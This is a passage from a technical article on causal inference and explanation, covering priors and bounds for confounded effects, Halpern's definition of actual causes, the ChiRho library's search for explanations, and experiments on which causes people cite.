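where B is the largest possible bias and V has a Beta((m − 1)/2, (m − 1)/2) distribution. The standard deviation of the bias works out at B/√m. With 100 hidden confounders, the "neutral" prior therefore says that the bias is typically about a tenth of its worst-case size. Zheng and colleagues recommend assuming the worst direction for each comparison unless there is real knowledge about it.

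The prior can also outweigh the data even when every confounder is recorded. Li and colleagues report a result by Antonio Linero about models in which the part describing who gets treated and the part describing outcomes have independent priors, as is usual. As the number of recorded covariates grows, many common priors of this kind put almost all their probability on treated and untreated patients being comparable, so strongly that no amount of data could overcome it.

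Bayesians can also give a causal assumption a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it, which Lattimore and Rohde count as an advantage. Suppose a researcher considers two hypotheses equally likely, one that there is no confounding, so q = 0.6, and the other that q could be anything. The average answer is 0.575. However, both hypotheses predict the same records, so the odds stay even no matter how many records the researcher collects. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes some models where this happens and others where the data shift the odds but never settle the question.

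The posterior for q does change if the prior links q to something recorded. For instance, a researcher may believe that untreated patients would respond roughly as treated ones did, so a high recovery rate among the treated raises the estimate of q. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show how data can become informative about an unidentified parameter in this way, and that a prior can sometimes make such a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense. But here the researcher can't use the records to check whether the link between the two groups is justified.

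The two sides don't disagree about the mathematics, and better reporting could address much of the critics' complaint. If the researcher prints the prior for q next to its posterior, a reader can see that they are identical. This requires a transparent parameterisation, which separates the parameters that the data inform from those they do not. Zheng and colleagues point out that the parameters that make the role of the data clearest may be the hardest to choose priors for, because scientists tend to have opinions about the effects of treatments and not about quantities like q.

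### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A researcher who doesn't want to choose a prior can report the bounds. The range from 0.3 to 0.8 is informative and follows from the two recorded figures alone. If the prior for the recorded quantities is flat, Ψ can't be independent of Ω here, because some possible records would force the effect above 0.9 and others would force it below 0.1. This rules out the case Lattimore and Rohde warn about, in which the data add nothing to the causal question. In their shorter paper, they note that useful bounds may remain when the posterior depends on the prior.

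Bounds are often too wide to act on. If a hospital wants to treat everyone only when more than half would recover, it can't decide from a range of 0.3 to 0.8. Analysts can use sensitivity analysis to work out how large the confounding would have to be to change the decision. The chance of recovery falls below one half if q is below 0.4, which is 20 percentage points lower than the recovery rate among treated patients. Doctors may be able to judge whether so large a difference is plausible, even if they could not agree on a full prior for q. Li and colleagues recommend the same approach for the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, repeating the analysis with values from 0 to 1.

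Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Zheng and colleagues use negative controls, which are treatments known to have no effect on the outcome. If such a treatment is associated with the outcome, the association must come from confounding. Suppose these associations imply that confounders explain at least 30 per cent of the variation in outcomes that the treatments leave unexplained, and the researcher assumes they explain at most 40 per cent. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, the range for any effect then shrinks to at most √(1 − 0.30/0.40), or half, of its former width.

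Counterfactual queries have bounds too. Earlier, two models gave 0.17 and 0.5 for the chance that a severely ill patient who stayed ill without the drug would have recovered with it. A perfect trial would show that 50 per cent of severe cases recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it. The share who would recover with the drug but not without it is therefore between 10 and 50 per cent. Dividing by the 60 per cent who stay ill without the drug gives a range from 0.17 to 0.83. The model that shares one noise number between the two worlds gives the lower bound.

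Calculating the bounds for larger models requires a computer. Balke and Pearl turned the problem into a linear program in 1997, but its size grows exponentially. Much of the difficulty comes from allowing for every way a variable might respond to its causes. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no causes has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible response patterns, which is 16 for two causes and more than four billion for five.

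Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, translate structural causal models into credal networks, which are Bayesian networks where each probability has a set of possible values. Existing algorithms for credal networks can then compute exact counterfactual bounds for some models. But Zaffalon and colleagues prove that computing these bounds is NP-hard in general, even for polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables.

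They therefore propose an approximation based on expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. It starts from a random guess about the hidden part of the model and adjusts it until the model fits the data. They run it from many starting points, compute the counterfactual each time and report the lowest and highest answers. In the example with q, every run would leave q where it started, because any value of q is consistent with the data. With 20 starting values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the reported range would on average be about 90 per cent as wide as the true one.

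The example also shows the main risk. The reported range always lies inside the true bounds, so it can be too narrow and suggest more certainty than is justified. Zaffalon and colleagues address this by calculating the probability that the range is within a given distance of the exact bounds. They report accurate results on artificial test problems after a fair number of runs, and apply the method to a study of palliative care.

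### An independence assumption that replaces the range with a number

In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) obtain single answers by adding an assumption. They begin with a mistake that Sander Beckers had found in Pearl's textbook. Pearl says the three-step recipe for counterfactuals also works for a causal Bayesian network, where chance enters through the probability tables and not only through noise terms. Suppose such a network contains a fair coin, X, and we see X = 1. Without any intervention, the probability that X = 1 must now be 1. The recipe gives 1/2 because it updates only the variables without parents and then tosses the coin again.

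To avoid this, Galhotra and Halpern follow Balke and Pearl and give each variable a hidden response function, which lists the value the variable would take for every setting of its parents. For a severely ill patient, this function specifies whether the patient would recover with the drug and whether they would recover without it. The probability tables determine the probability of each entry but not their joint distribution.

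They assume that all the entries are independent. Independence between the entries of different variables is equivalent to the independences that a Bayesian network already implies. They add independence between the entries of a single variable, so once we know the values of the other parents, knowing whether a patient would recover without the drug does not help us predict whether they would recover with it. The probability of any statement about interventions and actual events is then a sum of products of entries in the tables, although a complicated statement may require an enormous number of terms. If every relevant combination of parent values occurs in the data, we can estimate this probability without an experiment.

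This gives simple formulas for two quantities that researchers use in explaining outcomes. The probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it:

PN = Σ_z P(z | T = 1, Y = 1) P(Y = 0 | T = 0, z)

In the illness example, 29 of the 100 patients took the drug and recovered, 20 of them severely ill and nine mildly ill. So the probability of necessity is (20 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.2) / 29, or 0.48. A similar formula gives the probability of sufficiency, the chance that an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug. The ranges below are for the same graph and table of patients, without the assumption that a patient's two responses are independent:

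| | Range without the assumption | Value with the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.17 to 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.73 |

Neither the records nor a trial could show that 0.48 is right, so we can trust it only if it is reasonable to assume that a patient's responses with and without the drug are independent. Galhotra and Halpern consider this assumption appropriate when we can observe all the parents of the outcome, including any background factors, and those parents screen it off from everything else. Any remaining variation is then pure chance, like the variation between tablets in the headache example. If patients differ in some lasting way that nobody recorded, such as their general health, those who would recover without the drug are probably also more likely to recover with it. The two responses are then not independent, and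 the single figure is misleadingly precise.

The assumption doesn't help with the effect that lies between 0.3 and 0.8 either. There the hidden factor is a parent of recovery, so the records can't determine the probability table that the formulas use.

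## The case that explaining an outcome is a probabilistic query

The probability of necessity, the chance that a patient who recovered on the drug would have stayed ill without it, partly answers the question "Why did this patient recover?" Researchers who treat explanation as inference extend this idea. They first define, in terms of interventions on a model, when one event caused another in a particular case. They then calculate the probability, given the evidence, that the events meet this definition.

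The second step is straightforward in a structural causal model, where any statement about interventions is either true or false once we know the noise terms. Galhotra and Halpern therefore take the probability of such a statement to be the total probability of the noise values that make it true. If u stands for a full set of noise values and e for the evidence, then

P(C caused E | e) = Σ P(u | e), adding over every u for which C caused E

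Most of the difficulty lies in the first step, because the obvious definition fails.

### The but-for test

The but-for test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Courts use it, and it works well in simple cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. If the fire needed both, removing either would have prevented it, so both pass the test. But if either alone was enough, removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes and the fire seems to have no cause.

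Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, distinguish this problem, called overdetermination, from preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting. In the standard example of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the test, although almost everybody would say that it broke the bottle.

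With one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, the two stories have the same equation. The bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws, just as the forest burns if there is a match or lightning. No rule that uses only these variables can treat Suzy and Billy differently. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

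Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

In the actual case, Suzy hits and Billy does not.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causes in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern's version from 2015 is simpler. Take a structural causal model M with known noise values u. The event X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

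1. AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
2. AC2: There is a set W of other variables, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that φ does not happen if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values w.
3. AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ

where "⊨" means that the statement on the right is true in the model on the left, and the square brackets contain the interventions. W is the witness set. If it is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test.

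Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering. To see why, let W contain only "Billy hits", whose actual value is "no". If Suzy doesn't throw and we keep Billy's stone from hitting, the bottle stays intact. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone hits whether or not he throws. To save the bottle we would have to change what Suzy did, but the definition only lets us hold other variables at their actual values.

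In the example where either the match or the lightning was enough to start the fire, the match alone is still not an actual cause. Lightning is the only other variable, and when it is held at its actual value, the forest burns even without the match. Changing both events prevents the fire, so the match and the lightning together are an actual cause. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

The earlier definitions also allowed witnesses to take values they did not actually have, subject to further conditions. Under the 2001 version, this led to a strange result. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his. The 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 definition requires witnesses to keep their actual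 values, so B cannot be assumed to fire, and only C's shot is a cause.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. His main evidence is that it agrees with common judgements about standard examples, though not always. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in somebody's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. The victim survives. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so under Halpern's definition the antidote is an actual cause of survival. Most people would find that unreasonable, since the coffee would have been harmless if the bodyguard had done nothing. To avoid this result, Halpern adds considerations about which hypothetical situations are normal.

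The choice of variables also affects which events count as causes. In the fire example where either event was enough, we can add a variable for "match but no lightning". The forest now burns if there is lightning or if this new variable is true. If we hold the new variable at its actual value, false, and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is therefore an actual cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because including the variable shows that we care whether the fire was due to lightning.

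Both versions of the model give the same probabilities for match, lightning and fire, the same results for any intervention on the match or the lightning, and the same answer to every counterfactual about those three variables. Yet they give different causes for the same fire. Counterfactuals about the events of interest therefore do not always determine the actual cause, just as experimental results in the earlier examples did not always determine the counterfactuals.

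### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Pearl had already measured causation in single cases with probabilities, without a witness set. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give three definitions. Let Y₁ be the value that Y would take if we set X to 1, and Y₀ the value it would take if we set X to 0. Then

Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

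Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

PN and PS are the general forms of the quantities calculated earlier for the drug. PNS is the chance, among all cases, that the outcome would follow the cause both ways. A case of that kind must have either both events or neither, which gives

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

Suppose somebody drops a match with probability 0.7, lightning strikes independently with probability 0.4, and either is enough to start a fire. If there was a match and a fire, the match was necessary unless lightning also struck, so PN is 0.6. If there was neither a match nor a fire, a match would certainly have started one, so PS is 1. The formula gives PNS = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.6.

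We can calculate these values because we know exactly how fires start. For the patients in the illness example we know less. Tian and Pearl show that a trial and records together still fix all three quantities under monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened:

PN = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))) / P(X = 1, Y = 1) = (0.65 − 0.60) / 0.29 ≈ 0.17

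PS = (P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1)) / P(X = 0, Y = 0) = (0.70 − 0.65) / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

These are the lower ends of the ranges given earlier for the same patients. Tian and Pearl's upper bound for PN is 0.90 without assuming monotonicity or using severity. Taking severity into account reduced it to 0.76.

Tian and Pearl also connect PN with a rule that courts have often used. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. Courts have treated a relative risk above 2 as grounds for legal responsibility. If there is no confounding, then

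PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

so a relative risk above 2 means that the disease would more probably than not have been absent without the exposure. With monotonicity as well, the two sides are equal.

With confounding, the formula can go badly wrong. In the illness example, the recovery rates of 0.58 with the drug and 0.72 without it give 1 − 0.72/0.58 = −0.24, which can't be a probability. Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding, under monotonicity, adds

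(P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))) / P(X = 1, Y = 1) = (0.72 − 0.60) / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

which brings the result back to 0.17.

PN is still the but-for test, with a probability attached. If we know that both the match and the lightning occurred, PN is zero for each of them, and it is zero for Suzy's throw if we know that Billy threw too. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is "knowing which counterfactuals to compute", rather than calculating them. Halpern's witness sets address this problem, and the next step is to bring them into a probability model.

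### How ChiRho searches for causes

ChiRho is a software library from the Basis Research Institute that adds causal queries to the probabilistic programming language Pyro. Its main idea, described in the institute's *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, is that causal inference "simply reduces to probabilistic inference" in a program that runs several worlds at once. According to a note, the inference still depends on causal assumptions, which users have to write into the program.

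ChiRho runs the original program alongside versions changed by "do". All versions share the random choices that do not depend on the intervention. Unlike a twin network, ChiRho samples the rest separately for each version.

A transformation called SearchForExplanation applies this method to causes. Basis Research Institute's *Explainable reasoning with ChiRho (categorical variables)* lists five inputs: the possible values of the variables, the candidate causes, alternative values for those causes, candidate witnesses, and the outcome. Each run of the transformed program then goes as follows:

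1. For each candidate cause, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to change it.
2. For each candidate witness, it tosses another coin to decide whether to hold it at its actual value.
3. It runs the model in parallel worlds. In one, nobody interferes. In another, the chosen causes take their alternative values, which tests whether they were necessary. In a third, they take their proposed values, which tests whether they were sufficient.
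4. It gives the run a weight close to 1 if the outcome is absent from the second world and present in the third. Otherwise the weight is close to 0.

The average weight over many runs estimates the probability that the randomly chosen causes are necessary and sufficient in the randomly chosen context. The coins are ordinary random variables in the program, so a user can look at the runs where they landed a particular way. If the user also conditions on evidence, each run's weight includes the probability of that evidence.

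### The forest-fire runs

Basis Research Institute demonstrates this on the forest fire, with the same probabilities of 0.7 for the match and 0.4 for lightning. The model also includes an irrelevant variable for whether one of ChiRho's developers smiles. These are the results of 10,000 runs for each query, with no witnesses:

| Query | Average over all runs | Average over runs that changed every candidate | Exact value |
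|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.2973 | 0.5895 | 0.6 |
| Developer's smile | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Match, when match and lightning both occurred | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Match and lightning together, when both occurred | 0.0661 | 0.2690 | 0.28 |

The first raw figure is about half of 0.6 because the program leaves the match alone in half of the runs, and those runs get almost no weight. Keeping only the other half gives 0.5895. With about 5,000 runs left, the standard error is 0.007, so the difference from 0.6 could be chance. The tiny figures for the smile come from a small tolerance in the weights and can be treated as zero.

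The third row reproduces the failure of the but-for test. When both events occurred, the forest burns with or without the match, so the answer is zero. For the pair, the program changes both events only if two coin tosses come up the right way, which happens in a quarter of the runs. Selecting those runs gives 0.2690.

The exact value of 0.28 is the probability that both the match and the lightning occur, 0.7 × 0.4. Given that both occurred, removing them is certain to prevent the fire and restoring them is certain to start it. When Basis Research Institute selected runs in which both had occurred, the average was 1.0000. Somebody who wants to explain a particular fire needs the 1.0, since the 0.28 mainly reflects how often the two events coincide.

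The 0.6 for the match has a similar limitation. It is the PNS from before, an average over all situations, including those in which nobody drops a match. Suppose instead that we know only that the forest burned, which has probability 0.82. Bayes' rule then gives the answer to a more natural question:

| What happened | Probability given a fire | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Match only | 0.42 / 0.82 = 0.51 | The match |
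| Lightning only | 0.12 / 0.82 = 0.15 | The lightning |
| Both | 0.28 / 0.82 = 0.34 | The two together |

The unified view is strongest here because Halpern's definition identifies the cause in each possible situation, and conditioning gives the probability of each situation.

### The two stone-throwers

Basis Research Institute then turns to the Suzy and Billy example, renaming them Sally and Bill. In the first runs, both children are certain to throw, they never miss an intact bottle, and any hit shatters it. Without a witness, the average for Suzy's throw is 0.00001, because when the program removes her throw, Billy's stone hits and the bottle still shatters.

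The next query adds "Billy hits" as a candidate witness. The program now tosses one coin for Suzy's throw and one for the witness, which gives four equally likely kinds of run:

| Suzy's throw | "Billy did not hit" | Bottle in the second world | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Held fixed | Intact | 1 |
| Removed | Free to change | Shattered by Billy | 0 |
| Left alone | Held fixed | Shattered by Suzy | 0 |
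| Left alone | Free to change | Shattered by Suzy | 0 |

The average should therefore be 0.25 over all runs, or 0.5 over those that removed Suzy's throw. With 100,000 runs, ChiRho returned 0.2514 and 0.5031. The corresponding query for Billy's throw, with "Suzy hits" as the witness, returned 0.00001. Holding one fact fixed distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, as in Halpern's definition.

However, the 0.5 is the probability that the coin holds Billy's miss fixed, not a measure of how strongly Suzy's throw caused the shattering. If the program always held his miss fixed, the figure would be 1. If "Suzy hits" were a second candidate witness, it would be 0.25, since holding her hit fixed would shatter the bottle even without her throw. Halpern's definition requires only that some witness set works, so the test is whether the figure is above zero.

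Halpern's third condition is that a cause has no unnecessary parts. Removing both throws also saves the bottle in some runs, though Billy's throw contributed nothing. Basis Research Institute's *Actual Causality and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition* enforces this condition by making the program slightly less likely to change a candidate cause than to leave it unchanged. With a bias of 0.1, the program changes each candidate with probability 0.4. It changes only Suzy's throw with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and both throws with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Changing only Suzy's throw is therefore the most probable way to save the bottle, so the pair is not a minimal cause.

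This safeguard matters in another example, where the children may not throw or may miss, and we know only that the bottle shattered. Both throws are candidate causes and both hits are candidate witnesses. The average is 0.21 in runs that change only Suzy's throw and 0.07 in runs that change only Billy's. Basis Research Institute also calculates a "degree of responsibility" for each child from every run that changes that child's throw. It is 0.27 for Suzy and 0.20 for Billy.

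Billy's figure rises so much because half of the runs that count towards it also change Suzy's throw. Those runs average 0.34. The same calculation would give Billy a responsibility of 0.25 in the original story, where he certainly missed, but under Halpern's definition his throw is not part of a cause. Basis Research Institute cautions that such figures depend on settings like the probability of holding a witness fixed.

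The method does reproduce Halpern's verdicts in other cases. If a measure needs four of six votes to pass and gets exactly four, each supporter is an actual cause of its passing. If it gets five, no single supporter is a cause, but any two together are. In another case, a patient would die if he were treated on both Monday and Tuesday. Monday's treatment causes him not to be treated on Tuesday, which causes him to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, since he would also have survived without it. A chain of actual causes between two events therefore doesn't establish that the first caused the last, so each causal claim needs its own query.

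### What the user has to supply

ChiRho handles but-for causes, Pearl's PNS and Halpern's witnesses in the same way, without a separate algorithm for each. A single program describes how fires start or bottles break, one transformation turns that program into a search for causes, and a general-purpose sampler estimates the answer.

The user decides which causes, contexts and alternatives the program considers. The choice of causes can determine whether the program finds an explanation. When a match and lightning both occurred and either alone would have started the fire, the program finds no explanation if it considers only the match, but it finds the pair as an explanation if it also considers the lightning.

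The choice of alternative matters most for variables with more than two values. The friend who took 250 mg of aspirin had a headache for 100 minutes, and whether her dose was the reason it lasted more than an hour depends on the dose we compare it with. Her dose was the reason compared with 500 mg, which would have shortened the headache to 50 minutes in the model with shared noise, but not compared with 125 mg, which would have lengthened it to 200 minutes.

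The choice of context is harder to justify, as the bodyguard example shows. If the poison were the candidate witness, the program would hold it fixed in half of the runs that remove the antidote, and the victim would die in exactly those runs. The antidote would therefore score 0.5 as a cause of survival, the same score as Suzy's throw gets for breaking the bottle. Most people agree that Suzy's throw was a cause but deny that the antidote was, and the calculation doesn't distinguish the two cases. To get the expected answer, the user would have to leave the poison off the list of witnesses or lower the probability that the program holds it fixed.

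The library has defaults, documented in Basis Research Institute's *Source code for chirho.explainable.handlers.explanation*. If the user lists no witnesses, every variable except the outcome becomes a candidate witness. If the user gives no alternatives, the program draws them at random. There is no bias towards smaller causes unless the user sets one. These defaults save effort, but they can change the score. For Suzy's throw, a random alternative would be "throws" about half the time, which changes nothing, and her own hit would become a candidate witness. Her score in the runs that intervene on her throw would fall from 0.5 to about 0.125.

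Except in small models, users can't avoid these choices by trying everything. Even checking one candidate cause under Halpern's definition requires two hard searches, one for a witness set that works and one to confirm that no smaller cause has one. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. The algorithm starts from the outcome that did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values are compatible with it. In their tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, this was practical for up to 15 variables.

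Sampling can handle larger models. In a model without chance, one run that removes the outcome proves that a suitable witness set exists, but failing to find such a run is only weak evidence that none exists if suitable sets are rare. With 20 candidate witnesses there are more than a million possible sets, and if only one of them works, 10,000 runs have about a one per cent chance of trying it. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case sampling can take as much computation as checking every set.

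A complete list of causes may also contain more than one answer to the same question. For the broken bottle, Woydt and colleagues' algorithm returns two actual causes, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. Both meet all three of Halpern's conditions, so the conditions give no reason to mention only one.

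## The case that explanation also requires selection for an audience

Someone who asks why a bottle broke rarely wants a list of everything that passes a test for an actual cause. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, divide explanation into causal inference (finding out what happened) and causal selection (deciding which of the contributing causes to mention). In one of their examples, a driver on the way home from a party crashes on a winter road in Canada. We may have to infer that the driver was drunk and the road was icy. But even if we are sure that both contributed, drunk driving seems the better explanation, because it is illegal and ice is normal there in winter.

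### The most probable assignment

An older proposal from artificial intelligence treats explanation as inference alone. In 1988, Pearl defined the most probable explanation of some evidence e as the complete assignment of values to the variables that has the highest probability given e:

w\* = the assignment w that maximises P(w | e)

Take the forest fire again, where a match (probability 0.7) or lightning (probability 0.4) was enough to start it. Given a fire, the most probable assignment is "match only". Now add a variable for the brand of the match, with four equally common brands that burn equally well:

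| Assignment | Probability without the brand | Probability with the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Match only | 0.51 | 0.128 for each brand |
| Match and lightning | 0.34 | 0.085 for each brand |
| Lightning only | 0.15 | 0.146 |

The most probable explanation is now lightning and no match, although the probability that somebody dropped a match is still 0.85. Adding the brand changes which explanation is most probable because it splits up only the assignments that include a match, whereas adding a fair coin tossed in another town would have no such effect because it would halve every probability in the table.

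Chajewska and Halpern repeat an example from Pearl in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013, first presented in 1997). Given a patient's symptom, the probability of perfect health is 0.8 and the probability of a fatal disease is 0.2. A healthy patient will take one of eight equally likely holidays next year. If the model includes the holidays, good health is split into eight assignments with probability 0.1 each, so the fatal disease, at 0.2, becomes the best explanation of the symptom.

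To leave out brands and holidays, we have to allow partial assignments, but then making a statement vaguer never lowers its probability. "There was a match" has probability 0.85 given the fire, and "there was a match or lightning" has probability 1. Shimony therefore restricted which variables an explanation may omit, and counted only causal ancestors of the evidence as relevant. This removes the brand and the holidays. Chajewska and Halpern object that his explanations can still be long, because they must include at least one path from each piece of evidence back to a variable without parents.

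### Probability and explanatory power

Their more basic objection is that a probable explanation may do nothing to account for the outcome. Suppose a bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. We draw a coin at random, toss it and get tails. The coin probably still favours heads, but a bias towards heads is a strange explanation for tails.

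The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors required an explanation X to raise the probability of the outcome E, judged from what we believed before we learned of E. Chajewska and Halpern measure this with a ratio, which they call explanatory power:

EP(X, E) = P(E | X) / P(E)

| Explanation | Prior probability | Explanatory power | Probability given tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin favours heads | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
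| The coin favours tails | 0.01 | 8.33 | 0.08 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is the product of the other two. Ranking explanations by their probability given the evidence therefore takes explanatory power into account, but an explanation with little explanatory power can still rank high if its prior is high.

Explanatory power is not enough by itself either. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without explaining it. The statement "the forest burned and a coin landed heads" raises the probability of the fire to 1, the maximum explanatory power, but doesn't explain the fire. Chajewska and Halpern therefore require the facts in an explanation to come before the outcome in a causal graph, and they exclude anything we already know. They rank one explanation above another only if it is at least as good on both prior probability and explanatory power.

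This leaves many pairs unranked, including the two explanations for tails. If a sheltered part of a lawn is wet, "it rained" has the higher prior, while "it rained and was very windy" has the higher explanatory power. Chajewska and Halpern proposed that a computer system show both and let the user choose. They conceded that their ordering was too weak, and they had no principled way to strengthen it.

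They also point out that "why" can ask for the evidence behind a belief or the cause of an event. If we ask somebody why they believe it rained last night, "the grass was wet this morning" is a good answer. The same answer is useless if we ask why it rained, because only a cause can explain that.

### What the listener already knows

Chajewska and Halpern assumed for simplicity that the user knows whatever the system knows. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to a particular person's knowledge. Let K be the set of possibilities that the listener has not ruled out, where each possibility gives a value to every noise term. Then X = x explains an outcome φ to this listener if it meets four conditions:

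1. EX1: φ happens in every possibility in K, so the listener accepts that it happened.
2. EX2: X = x is a cause of φ in every possibility in K where X = x is true. At this stage the cause may have unnecessary parts.
3. EX3: No smaller part of X = x meets EX2.
4. EX4: X = x is true in some of the possibilities in K and false in others, so the listener neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

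Halpern and Pearl use an example from Gärdenfors to show that a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, has lung cancer. Someone who knows the dangers of asbestos but not his job needs to hear about the job, while a friend who knows only about the job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. To cover the friend's case, they let an explanation include statements about the causal model as well as facts about the case at hand.

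If a listener knows that a fire could only have been caused by a match and lightning together, seeing the fire is enough to deduce both. Under EX4, nothing then explains the fire to this listener. Halpern later relaxed EX4. Under his newer definition, set out in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), a match explains such a fire to somebody who already knew about the lightning, but the explanation is "trivial" because the listener could have deduced it.

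EX2 is strict, because a single possibility in which X = x is true but not a cause disqualifies the explanation. Halpern and Pearl therefore also define partial explanations. The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that X = x is a cause of φ, given that X = x is true. Suppose Victoria is tanned and went to the Canary Islands, and that, given those facts, the probability that it was sunny there is 0.9. If it was not sunny, her tan came from a salon. Her holiday is then a partial explanation of her tan, with goodness 0.9.

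We can apply this to the severely ill patient who did not get the drug and did not recover. Halpern and Pearl allow definitions of a cause other than their own, so we can count a fact as a cause if changing only that fact would have led to recovery. In the model with one noise number N per patient, this patient's N is between 0.4 and 1, and the drug would have led to recovery with probability 0.17. A mild illness would have led to recovery without the drug if N was below 0.8.

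| What the listener knows, besides the outcome | What we can add | Goodness |
|---|---|---|
| The patient went without the drug | The illness was severe | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| The illness was severe | The patient went without the drug | 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 |
| Both | Nothing | No explanation |

The patient's history is the same in every row, but the right thing to say differs. In the last row the listener still doesn't know N, but noise terms can't appear in an explanation. If we added a variable "frailty" equal to N, frailty could appear in one. Halpern and Pearl remark that people often create explanations by naming things, as when they introduce gods to explain mysterious events or doctors name a cluster of symptoms.

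A partial explanation can have high goodness and high probability yet tell the listener almost nothing. If a listener is very slightly unsure whether there was oxygen in the forest, "there was oxygen" can be such an explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl rule it out with a causal version of explanatory power, under which a falling barometer has no power to explain rain. Goodness, probability and explanatory power often conflict, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for weighing them against one another.

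### Which cause people mention

Experiments show that people select among the causes they know about in a fairly regular way. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution*, a 2026 manuscript, reports an experiment in which 215 participants explained outcomes in scenarios where they could not observe some of the variables. The outcome revealed the hidden values completely in some cases and only partly in others, and the experimenters also varied how common each event was. Participants inferred the hidden events from the evidence. They tended to select the rarer cause when the outcome needed both, and the more common cause when either was enough.

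Quillien's counterfactual effect size model gives one account of this pattern. Its premise is that people imagine many alternatives to what happened. As in Lucas and Kemp's model of counterfactuals, s is the probability that a cause keeps its actual value. The score of a cause is the correlation between that cause and the outcome across the alternatives. With s = 0.7, the value that Droop and colleagues use, these are the scores for a forest fire when a match and lightning both occurred:

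| | Match (probability 0.7) | Lightning (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The fire needed both | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Either was enough | 0.41 | 0.27 |

When the fire needs both the match and the lightning, the match is present in most of the imagined alternatives, so whether there is a fire depends mainly on the lightning. When either is enough, the outcome changes only in alternatives where both are missing. Lightning is missing more often than the match, so whether there is a fire depends more often on the match.

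The manuscript reports that a group of related models captured the qualitative patterns across a wide range of scenarios. An earlier experiment by Droop and colleagues, with 284 participants, gives a more detailed comparison. In one of their stories, a chef passes a test by finishing a main course or a dessert in time, provided the judge likes it. Other versions required both dishes. Participants knew which dishes the chef had finished but not which ones the judge liked, and they chose one fact as the explanation for the result. The experiment used 12 combinations of rule, finished dishes and result, and three sets of probabilities.

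The full model gives each fact a score:

score = effect size × P(fact | evidence) × (1 if the fact is an actual cause, otherwise 0)

It converts the scores into choices by making the probability of choosing a fact proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ measures randomness and is the only number fitted to the data. Droop and colleagues then removed one or more parts of the model to see how much each contributed. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit:

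| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Full model | −5112 |
| Without selection | −4257 |
| Without inference | −5442 |
| Without selection or inference | −5083 |
| Without the check for actual causes | −5075 |

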